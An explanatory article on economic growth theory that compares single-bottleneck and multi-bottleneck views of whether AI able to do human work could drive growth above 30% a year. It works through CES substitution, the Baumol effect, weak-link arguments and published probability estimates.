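# Single-bottleneck and multi-bottleneck models of economic growth, and whether AI could produce explosive growth

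## Bottlenecks, substitution and what counts as explosive growth

World output grows by about 3% a year, and income per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. Most economists who forecast growth expect similar rates for the rest of this century. Computer scientists and futurists, and more recently some economists, have argued that artificial intelligence able to do human work would make the world economy grow at least ten times as fast. Davidson (2021) weighed the two forecasts in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and found that economic theory rules out neither.

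Much of the disagreement over whether AI could produce explosive growth is about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is an input or task whose scarcity limits total output, so that more of everything else adds little. In 2022, the writer Magnus Vinding described the two opposing views as models. In Model 1, the cognitive abilities of individual humans are by far the main driver of economic and technological progress, and by far its main bottleneck. In Model 2, they are one bottleneck among many, alongside scientific instruments, manufacturing, energy harvesting and all the other tools people need to make the next generation of tools.

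The models differ on what happens once machines outdo people at thinking. In Model 1, human thinking stops being the limit, AI systems take over the work of improving themselves, and growth breaks from its past trend, with the economy doubling within months or weeks. In Model 2, progress continues roughly along its existing trend, because bottlenecks in manufacturing and energy remain and become more limiting, even when machines surpass 80, 90 or 100 percent of human cognitive abilities. Vinding leans towards Model 2, partly because growth rates have fallen while computers improved. But he called both models extremely simple and placed them at opposite ends of a spectrum, and some people's views don't fit neatly on it. The economist Robin Hanson, for instance, doubts that a single self-improving system will take off on its own, but thinks a wider economy of machines is quite likely to produce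 explosively fast growth.

People at the two poles disagree partly because "intelligence" has two meanings. It can mean an individual's mental ability, roughly what IQ tests measure, or the ability to achieve goals in general. Sending a ship to the moon takes far more of this general ability than any individual has. Someone who thinks individual mental ability makes up most of the general ability to achieve goals will tend towards Model 1.

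The debate continues. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between AI researchers' and economists' forecasts largely to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious constraints, with some forecasting output only 4% higher by 2040. Vinding's models are described in words, and "main bottleneck" could mean several things, but growth economics has tools for defining the term exactly.

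### Inputs that grow and inputs that do not

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Typical inputs are capital (machines, factories), labour, skills and the level of technology. A growth model's predictions depend on the formula and on how each input changes over time. Davidson separates endogenous inputs, whose path the model determines, from exogenous ones, whose path the modeller takes from outside the model, for example by using United Nations population projections for the future workforce.

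An accumulable input is one that people can increase by investing output. Machines are accumulable because a firm can spend part of this year's output on them and produce more next year. Land is not accumulable, and neither are workers today, since rich societies do not turn extra output into extra people.

Suppose output is $K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$, where $K$ is the stock of machines and $L$ the number of workers. Doubling both doubles output. Doubling only the machines raises it by 26%, and the next 26% takes twice as many additional machines as the first, so investment alone runs into diminishing returns. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain that capital usually accumulates with output while labour does not, so labour becomes scarcer relative to capital and limits growth. Sustained growth then requires technology that makes each worker more productive.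 In the developed world, such technology has raised workers' productivity by about 2% a year.

Now let machines do everything that workers do. The simplest version in Trammell and Korinek is

$$Y = AK + BL,$$

where $A$ is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year and $B$ is the productivity of a worker. The stock of machines can grow exponentially even if nobody ever improves the design. If $A$ rises as well, growth itself speeds up: in their illustration the robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, build their whole case on this change in the status of labour, from an input that investment cannot buy to one that it can. (A second loop, in which output pays for research and research raises output, strengthens the effect.)

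It also matters whether a gain recurs. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in output's growth rate. The two can look identical over a short period. For example, an invention that raises output by 20% over ten years adds almost two percentage points to annual growth for that decade, after which growth returns to its previous rate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) use a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira to show how automation can raise growth. Machines do a share $\alpha$ of the work, and output per person grows in the long run at $g/(1-\alpha)$, where $g$ is the growth rate of technology. If $g$ is 1%, raising the machines' share from one third to two thirds permanently raises growth from 1.5% to 3% a year, because each gain in output buys more machines and machines now contribute more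 to production. But they point out that automation continued throughout the twentieth century while growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly stable. To fit that record, they prefer to change the model by assuming that tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures that difficulty. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers raise the ratio of the first to the second by σ percent. A constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function combines tasks into output with a single σ throughout. For two equally weighted tasks, *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) uses the form

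$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 X_1^{\rho}+\tfrac12 X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where, for present purposes, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts done of each task.

Suppose both tasks start at 1, so that output is also 1. The second stays at 1 while machines make the first more and more productive. Output then depends on σ as follows.

| σ | First task rises to 10 | First task rises to 100 | First task rises without limit |
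|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output is the smaller of the two) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | unbounded |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | unbounded |

In the top row, the two tasks are like left and right shoes, so more of one is worthless without more of the other. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to $2/(1/X_1+1/X_2)$. As $X_1$ grows while $X_2$ stays at 1, $1/X_1$ approaches zero and output approaches 2. Most of that gain comes early, and going from a hundredfold improvement in the first task to an infinite one adds only about 1% to output.

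At σ = 1, output is $\sqrt{X_1X_2}$ and has no ceiling. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, which Robert Solow used in the original version of the standard growth model. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the CES function as a later generalisation that let σ vary. At this borderline value, output still requires some of each task, but enough of one makes up for any shortage of the other. Above 1, output is possible even without the second task.

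Tasks with σ below 1 are complements, and the slowest-improving of them is what economists call a weak link. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the ceiling in general form. If a group of tasks accounting for a share $s$ of spending becomes infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

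When $s$ and σ are both one half, this gives the factor of 2 in the table. Their example is software, which makes up about 2% of US output. At σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in everything that software now does would raise the level of output once, by about 2%.

The exponent rises steeply as σ nears 1. For the two equal tasks above, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5, 8 at σ = 0.75 and 512 at σ = 0.9. So σ below 1 guarantees a ceiling, but it may be too high to notice. The example also holds the second task at 1, which is pessimistic. If half the workforce had been doing the first task and could move to the second, every finite ceiling in the table would double.

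At σ = 0.5, when the first task reaches 100, its share of spending has fallen from one half to about 1%, and further progress on it adds little to total output. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy while slower sectors take up a larger share. Growth ends up depending on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

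Substitution between tasks, which σ describes, is different from substitution between a machine and a person at the same task. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so a task's output is the sum of what machines and people produce, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks remain complements. One can therefore consistently believe that AI will replace people completely at coding and that coding cannot replace plumbing. The claim that "AI substitutes for labour" could refer to either kind of substitution, and the two have very different consequences for growth.

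The value of σ can also depend on whether it describes a single firm or a whole economy. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as in the top row of the table. Under some further assumptions, an economy of such firms behaves like a CES function with σ above zero but still below 1. An economy can therefore be more flexible than a single production line, which one missing step can halt.

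### What counts as explosive

Davidson calls growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% in a year. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, and in a little over two and a half years at 30%. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used a slightly lower range, 20 to 30% a year, to define "transformative AI", and described it as roughly ten times the current pace.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from that ratio, asking whether AI could make growth an order of magnitude faster than is typical in today's frontier economies. They define this as world output in some year exceeding 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. Using the earlier peak excludes rapid growth that is only recovery from a disaster. As long as normal growth is about 3%, a tenfold acceleration is equivalent to Davidson's threshold. If normal growth fell to 1%, a tenfold acceleration would reach only 10%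 and fall short of that threshold.

Mathematical models often mean something else by an explosion. Aghion and colleagues distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every moment, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a definite date. The second sounds like a mistake, but it follows from a simple equation. Let technology $A$ improve at the rate

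$$\dot A = A^{1+\phi}.$$

With φ = 0, this is ordinary exponential growth. With φ = 1 and a starting value of 1, the solution is $A = 1/(1-t)$. Technology reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 10 at time 0.9. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and technology becomes infinite at time 1. No physical economy reaches that point, so such a model describes growth that keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it.

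These definitions can classify the same growth path differently. An economy that jumped to 30% growth and stayed there would be explosive by Davidson's definition but would not count as Type I or Type II, because its growth rate would not keep rising. The faster of two simulations in Jones and Tonetti reaches infinite income around 2060, which makes it a Type II explosion, yet they call it "notably slow". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones, puts growth in the fastest of Jones's main scenarios at 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% by then. Two people who both forecast an "explosion" can therefore disagree by more than a factor of two about growth in a given year.

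Vinding attributes doublings of the economy within months or weeks to Model 1. He calculates that an economy that doubles every two months grows by 6,300% a year, and one that doubles every week grows by more than 400 quadrillion percent. An argument that establishes 30% growth does very little to establish these much higher rates. From here on, "explosive growth" means world output growing by 30% a year or more, except where it is defined as output becoming infinite in finite time.

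Any such threshold is defined in terms of measured output. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that theory alone does not settle how full automation would affect measured output once new kinds of goods appear. Erdil and Besiroglu stipulate that they mean output, including new products, as statistical agencies would measure it under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies. This makes clear what they are forecasting, but measured output still might not track how much life had changed.

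### Counting bottlenecks and relieving them

The number of bottlenecks does not by itself determine whether growth is explosive, because it also matters whether AI can relieve them. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, output has a ceiling of 2 only because the second task stays at 1. If machines take over that task too, and improve at it as quickly as at the first, output rises at the same rate as both and the ceiling disappears. But if growth had a single bottleneck that AI could not supply, such as land, abundant machine thinking would add little.

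Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over "the vast majority of the weak links", so the big gains come late. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting an expectation of much faster progress, in which automated AI engineers would themselves solve "all the remaining bottlenecks". Both statements presuppose many bottlenecks but differ on how soon AI would remove them. Vinding's Model 2 combines two claims, that many things limit growth and that AI will leave most of them in place, and someone can accept the first while rejecting the second.

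## The case that human labour is the one bottleneck

People who hold this view accept that an economy needs steel, electricity, factories and many other inputs besides labour. Unlike labour today, those other inputs can be accumulated. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper by Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked at the research institute, describes labour as "likely the only key economic input" that people cannot readily scale up as the economy grows.

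This claim is broader than Vinding's Model 1 because the scarce input is all human work, including manual work, and not just human thinking.

### When output made more people

For most of history, extra output was largely extra food, which allowed more people to survive. The larger population came up with more ideas about how to farm, build and trade, and these raised output again. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop.

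The loop can speed up because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If a country doubles its factories and the workers in them, its output doubles. It doesn't need a second set of designs, because the new factories can use the existing ones. If the designs improve as well, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale and trace the point about ideas to a 1990 paper by Paul Romer.

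By Davidson's figures, world economic growth took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Someone in 1750 who ruled out any growth rate the world had not yet seen would have wrongly ruled out the rates of the twentieth century.

Some evidence for the loop does not depend on estimates of ancient output. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Hunter-gatherers lived in all five at the start, in very different numbers. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the regions presumably differed in other ways too, and Davidson leaves open whether something other than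 population explains the ranking better.

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of the loop to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The model's median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043. However, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, more than double the normal rate. It also underpredicts growth around the industrial revolution, which suggests that something besides the loop also raised growth then.

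The data before 1500 are poor, and Davidson thinks growth might have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case, growth may have risen in one slow step between 1500 and 1900, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed, and the loop would explain less of history. Davidson still thinks the loop probably played an important part. He adds that the step view does not rule out explosive growth unless its proponents can explain why one step happened and another cannot.

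### When the link broke

Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change known as the demographic transition. From then on, more output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. If the loop was driving the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and the steady growth in income per head since then suggests it did. Roodman's model assumes output still produces more people, which may be why its forecast for 2020 was so far off.

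A rival explanation for why growth stopped accelerating is that research became too hard. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated in 2020 that ideas have been getting much harder to find in the United States, with ever more researchers producing only constant growth. If steeply diminishing returns ended the acceleration, adding AI researchers might not restart it. Davidson looked into this and concluded that the demographic transition was the crucial factor. A small model shows why and gives the exact condition under which AI labour would make growth explode.

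### The condition for an explosion

Let output be

$$Y = A\,K^{a}L^{b}T^{c},\qquad a+b+c=1,$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $K$ the stock of machines, $L$ the number of workers and $T$ the amount of land. This is the Cobb-Douglas function, so σ is 1. The exponents are income shares: if $b$ is 0.6, workers receive 60% of all income.

Each year the economy spends a fixed share of output on machines and another fixed share on research. Let $X$ be the total it has spent so far. If machines do not wear out, $K$ is proportional to $X$. Cumulative research is proportional to $X$ as well, and it raises technology with returns $r$, so that $A$ is proportional to $X^{r}$. Holding workers and land fixed,

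$$Y \propto X^{r}\cdot X^{a}=X^{r+a}.$$

$X$ itself grows each year by a fixed share of $Y$. Dividing that increase by $X$ gives its growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot X}{X}\propto X^{\,r+a-1}=X^{\,r-(b+c)}.$$

The last step holds because the shares sum to 1. If $r$ is smaller than $b+c$, the exponent is negative and growth slows as investment accumulates. If they are equal, growth is steady. If $r$ is larger, growth keeps accelerating, and output becomes infinite at a definite date. So growth explodes, in this mathematical sense, when the returns to research exceed the combined income share of the inputs that investment cannot increase. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition as $r+d>1$, where $d$ is the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in all the inputs that investment can increase, with technology held fixed.

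To put a number on $r$, take the equation that Jones and Tonetti use for the production of ideas. Written for technology $A$ and research spending $R$, it is

$$\dot A \propto R^{\lambda}A^{\phi},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}.$$

(Here φ is the whole exponent on $A$, so it is one higher than the φ in the earlier explosion equation.) They take λ = 1 (doubling research spending doubles the pace of progress) and φ = −2 (each advance makes the next one harder) from Bloom and his co-authors. These values give $r = 1/3$. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, from the same estimates.

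Research has severely diminishing returns. With these values, the growth rate of technology is proportional to $R/A^{3}$, so each time technology doubles, research spending must be eight times as high to keep technology growing at the same rate.

Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income in American private business at 0.42 in 2023, which leaves about 0.6 for labour. If AI and robots took over everything workers do, investment could increase the supply of labour, and only land would stay fixed. The table uses illustrative land shares of 0.05 and 0.10.

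| Inputs that investment cannot increase | Their share, $b+c$ | $r-(b+c)$ | Growth rate after $X$ rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour (ignoring land) | 0.60 | −0.27 | 0.54 times the old rate |
| Borderline case | 0.33 | 0 | unchanged |
| Land only, larger share | 0.10 | +0.23 | 1.7 times the old rate |
| Land only, smaller share | 0.05 | +0.28 | 1.9 times the old rate |

Research is equally hard in every row, but the research budget grows at different rates. When technology doubles, the cost of further progress rises eightfold. In the first row, output and the research budget rise only 4.6-fold during that doubling, so progress slows. In the last two rows, they rise 13- or 14-fold, which more than covers the higher cost.

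The first row holds the workforce constant. If the workforce grows by 1% a year instead, output growth in this model settles at 2.25% a year, or 1.25% per head. Without population growth, income growth would fade, so Davidson expects that, barring advanced AI, economic growth will slow this century as population growth does.

By the same inequality, once higher output no longer led to more people, $r$ would have had to exceed 0.6 for growth to keep accelerating. That requires φ above about −0.67, which means far milder diminishing returns than Bloom and his co-authors found. So the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had been considerably easier. This supports Davidson's reading, but only within a model that already treats the loop as the main driver of growth.

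Replacing human thinking alone would not quite be enough. In one exercise, Jones and Tonetti assume that half of what workers earn is for cognitive work. If AI takes over that half, the remaining human work has a share of 0.3, and adding land brings the total share of fixed inputs to between 0.35 and 0.40, just above the threshold of one third. A modestly higher $r$ would reverse this result. On these numbers, machines would also have to do a good deal of physical work, though not all of it. It would be enough for AI to take over between a half and two thirds of labour's income.

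All of this assumes σ = 1. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, land keeps the same share of income however scarce it becomes relative to machines. If σ were below 1, land's share would rise towards 1 as the other inputs grew, and would eventually exceed $r$ and end the acceleration. Jones and others make this the core of their weak-link objection, since any human task that AI could not do would have the same effect. If σ were above 1, land's share would shrink and the condition would become easier to meet.

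The inequality also does not determine how long the acceleration takes. In this model, if land's share is 0.05 and output is growing at 3% a year when labour becomes accumulable, growth takes about 135 years to reach 30%. If automation first raises growth to 10%, going from 10% to 30% takes about 30 years. An argument for explosive growth this century therefore has to include a reason for growth to jump at the start, as well as a reason for it to keep rising.

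### The trouble with infinite output

One objection to these models is that a theory that predicts infinite output should not be trusted about anything. The economist Robert Solow once remarked that claiming a quantity will eventually pass any bound is very different from claiming it will do so "before Christmas".

Davidson replies that theories in the natural and social sciences often hold only within a certain range, so a model can fail at its limit and still describe the acceleration before it. In the example with a land share of 0.05, growth passes 30% about 15 years before output becomes infinite. Physical limits that bind only late could therefore rule out infinite output without changing the forecast of 30% growth.

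The case also does not require infinite output. Suppose machines do all the work, technology has reached its physical ceiling $A_{max}$, the economy saves a share $s$ of output, and machines wear out at the rate $\delta$. Output then grows at $sA_{max}-\delta$ a year, a constant rate that could be very high. Other models produce only a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite.

The reply removes a reason for dismissing the models, but it does not show that they hold for growth as high as 30%. The fact that the loop must stop somewhere is little help in judging whether it stops at 10% growth or at 300%. Davidson grants that limits will eventually end the process, and argues only that this is weak evidence that they are close.

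### Three drivers of faster growth

The first of Erdil and Besiroglu's three reasons to expect explosive growth is increasing returns. They note that combined returns to labour and capital currently seem to be well above the 0.68 that their version of the condition requires. They also regard the underlying theory as fairly well supported. It explains why growth accelerated when technology limited population, why the acceleration ended when population growth slowed, and why long-run growth has never been far above the fastest rates at which populations grow. They still give some weight to rival theories in which institutions matter more than the number of people.

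Their second driver is the speed at which a digital workforce could expand, and it can supply the initial jump. It works even if technology never improves. Output depends on workers, human or digital, and on other capital, with a labour share of 0.7. The economy buys digital workers at a price $\bar c$ each and saves a fraction $s$ of its output. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year when

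$$\bar c \le s^{10/7}\times \$150{,}000.$$

To estimate the price, they use Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{15}$ computer operations a second. Hardware that fast costs about $15,000 at 2023 prices. The required saving rate is then about 20%, which is within the normal range for rich countries.

The calculation is rough in several places. Their chip prices cover three years of use, but the $15,000 is closer to the cost of one year. A digital worker would cost about $37,500 for three years, and at that price the required saving rate rises to about 38%. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the rate they cite, the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over three years. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters more. If the brain performs $10^{16}$ operations a second, which they treat as a high estimate, the price becomes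 $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. The formula also leaves out robot bodies and assumes that AI software accomplishes as much with each operation as a brain does.

Robin Hanson made a similar argument in 2001. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of his model, costly machines first do only the jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, and later do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3% a year before the change and by around 40% a year after it, roughly the rate at which computing capacity was improving.

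One criticism of this second driver is that digital workers do not consume as people do. Doubling the population can double world output without making anyone richer, because there are twice as many consumers. The extra output from digital workers would have to be more or better goods for the same number of people, which might be harder to achieve without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this criticism has some merit, but answer that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over, and that existing technology already provides that standard for some.

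The third driver is a one-time surge, which can happen even if AI never takes over some tasks. Suppose that σ is 0.5, AI makes 90% of tasks practically free, and everyone moves to the remaining 10%. Output rises a hundredfold and then stops rising, so this is a level effect and would not give lasting explosive growth. Whether the surge itself counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth averages 58% a year if the surge takes ten years and 6% if it takes 80. The average is above 30% for any period shorter than about 17 years.

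Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the least robust of the three arguments. It treats AI as infinitely productive at the tasks it takes over, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce. They also have no good evidence on what fraction of tasks would be left to humans, and the surge depends heavily on that fraction.

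### How confident its holders are

Even if labour is the only important bottleneck now, another could take its place. Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate the chance of this from history. Growth rates have risen roughly thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population growth, appeared along the way. Treating this as a typical frequency, they get a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises a further tenfold. A frequency based on a single event is weak evidence, and they don't rely on it. After considering land, energy and the speed of investment, they judge it "unlikely" that such an input prevents explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 10% to 33%.

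They consider other objections, including regulation, slow automation and unexpectedly hard research, and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to be decisive. Several such probabilities can still combine into a large one, although it would be smaller than their sum because many of the objections would succeed or fail together. They conclude that, given AI that can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, and they call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. Elsewhere in the paper, and in Epoch AI's summary, the roughly even odds apply to widespread automation and explosive growth both happening this century, which is a stronger claim.

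Davidson is more cautious. In his main text he puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 10%. This combines a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time with a chance of more than one third that it then produces explosive growth. These are lower bounds, and an appendix gives an overall figure of about 30%. The estimate of when AI will arrive dates from 2021 and has little bearing on bottlenecks. The estimate of its effect on growth is his judgement of the economic argument, and it is well short of certainty because he takes other bottlenecks seriously. He thinks it less than 50% likely that one of them would prevent 30% growth, but says he is deeply uncertain and has spent very little time on the question.

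## The case that many bottlenecks hold growth back together

The condition for an explosion, $r > b+c$, assumes that σ is 1. Economists who stress bottlenecks think σ is below 1. If they are right, when AI takes over some tasks, the remaining tasks limit growth instead.

### Chains of tasks

In 1993, Michael Kremer published a theory of production named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a product has its full value only if workers get every step right, and extra effort on one step cannot make up for a mistake in another. If a product takes ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. If machines perfect nine of the steps, the success rate rises to 90%, and only improving the tenth step can raise it further.

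The remaining human step also becomes more valuable. Perfecting it would have added 4 percentage points to the success rate before the machines arrived, and it adds 10 afterwards. Jones argues that this is why bottlenecks earn high returns, and he gives radiologists as an example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet today there are more of them and they are paid more. Jones says this is because they do more than read scans, but hospitals being slow to rely on AI could also explain it.

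Jones developed the idea for whole economies in 2011, calling it "weak links". His recent examples include supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that chipmakers depend on.

A small calculation shows how the limit moves from one task to another. Suppose an economy has three tasks and σ is 0.5. Leaving out the weights, output is

$$Y=\frac{1}{1/X_1+1/X_2+1/X_3}.$$

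If the economy does 1 unit of the first task, 10 of the second and 100 of the third, output is 0.90. Doubling the first task raises output by 82%. The next four doublings add 69%, 53%, 36% and 22%, because the second task limits output more and more. Doubling the second task would have added only 5% at the start, but after these five doublings it would add 55%. So relieving the worst bottleneck can help a great deal, though less each time, and the other tasks always limit output to some extent.

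### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect works through prices. When a task becomes cheaper and σ is below 1, buyers use more of it, but not enough to offset the fall in price. Its share of spending therefore shrinks, and further progress on it adds less to overall growth.

Suppose two sectors each start with half of all spending. Output grows by 5% a year in one and by 1% in the other, σ is 0.5, and no workers or machines move between them.

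| Year | Fast sector's share of spending | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 1.1% |

Overall growth falls by almost two thirds, although neither sector has slowed down. (It would fall more gradually if workers could move to the slow sector.)

If AI raised the fast sector's growth to 20% a year, total output would at first grow by 10.5% a year. But the sector's share would shrink sooner, and by year 25 overall growth would be 1.2%, lower than in the original example, although output would be about 36% higher than in that example. Faster progress in one sector thus makes both the gain and the slowdown come sooner.

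The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates the effect with an economy that produces only essays and buildings. Making writing a hundred times faster might just double the economy's size, because essays cannot substitute for buildings. The article also draws on work by the economists Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who use the Baumol effect to explain why televisions and food have become cheap while healthcare and education have become expensive. It cites research by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson that found uneven innovation across sectors has slowed American productivity growth.

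Computers are perhaps the most relevant case. Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times as productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. AI that also made that decision would remove this weak link. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to about 3.0%. Firms found many new uses for computers in those years, which should have raised the share, so the fall in price must have outweighed them. This is the expected result if σ is below 1, although evidence from one type of equipment is not enough to establish σ for the whole economy.

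Coey (2025) argues that people make too much of the effect on overall growth, because AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards even if the Baumol effect makes growth stagnate. The objection is fair, since slow growth can follow a large rise in the level of output, but it does not support the case for lasting growth of 30%.

### Why capital's share has stayed fairly steady

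The Baumol effect also helps to explain why a long history of automation has not left the owners of machines with most of the income. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, machines do a fraction β of tasks and workers do the rest. With units chosen so that one machine or one worker does one unit of a task,

$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}}=\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/\sigma}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{-(1-\sigma)/\sigma}.$$

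The first factor rises as machines take over more tasks. The second falls as machines become more plentiful, because the tasks they already do become cheap. Suppose σ is 0.5, machines do half of all tasks, and there are two machines for each worker. Capital then receives one third of income. If the number of machines doubles and they take over no new tasks, capital's share falls to 20%. It stays at one third if the fraction of tasks done by machines also rises from 50% to 59%.

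Better machines have the same effect as more machines. In a 2024 model by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, machines improve at different rates on different tasks. As Charles Jones and Tonetti summarise it, automation raises capital's share of income, better machines lower it, and the two effects can balance well before automation is complete, giving steady growth.

Jones and Tonetti's figures fit this account. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose from 0.35 to 0.42. The income shares come from official statistics, but for the automation estimates they asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to classify tasks decade by decade, a measurement they call "heroic".

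The share of tasks that are automated can approach 100% without growth accelerating. In one of the simulations by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and capital's share of income levels off at around one third. With σ at 0.5, long-run growth of 2% a year would require machines to take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Workers are left with fewer and fewer tasks, but those tasks are scarce and expensive, so labour keeps about two thirds of income.

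This balance is not guaranteed. Aghion and colleagues write that the outcome depends on details of automation that economists do not yet know enough about. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share in their model rises to 100% and labour stops limiting growth. Capital's steady share in the past shows that the two forces roughly offset each other, but they might stop doing so if AI greatly sped up one of them.

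### Infinite productivity at some tasks

The ceiling formula that Jones and Tonetti use turns the weak-link idea into numbers. To derive it, divide all tasks into those that AI will make infinitely productive, $X_1$, and the rest, $X_2$. Write $m=(1-\sigma)/\sigma$, which is positive when σ is below 1. The CES production function is then

$$Y^{-m}=a_1X_1^{-m}+a_2X_2^{-m},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each group's share of total cost equals its share of the right-hand side. If the first group accounts for a share $s$, the second term must equal $(1-s)Y^{-m}$.

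Now let $X_1$ become infinite. Its exponent is negative, so the first term vanishes and only the second remains:

$$Y_{new}^{-m}=(1-s)\,Y^{-m},\qquad \frac{Y_{new}}{Y}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/m}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this first to software and then to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. With labour at two thirds of output and cognitive work at half of that, $s$ is one third.

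| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of cost, $s$ | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(The paper's text gives about 18% for cognitive work at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.) Even the largest gain in the table would have to arrive within five years to produce average growth of 30%.

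The formula assumes that nothing else changes, including the inputs to the remaining tasks. If AI did all cognitive work, half of labour by value could move to the remaining tasks, which would raise output further. Firms would also invest part of the extra output in new machines. Much of research is cognitive work, so technology would probably improve faster too. The table therefore shows only the direct effect of making current work free.

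### Small gains and the dispute over the next decade

σ matters so much here because the gain in productivity is infinite. For small gains it hardly matters, and the best-known dispute about AI's near-term effect on growth was over small gains. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in the same year with an estimate of 0.7 points.

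Both figures come from multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu used a little under 5% of tasks and a saving of roughly 15%, which gives about 0.7% over the decade. Putting 5% and 15% into the CES formula gives a ten-year gain of 0.7% if σ is 0.3 and 0.8% if σ is 1. The strength of bottlenecks therefore changes the ten-year gain by about 0.1 percentage points, while the two estimates differ by about six points.

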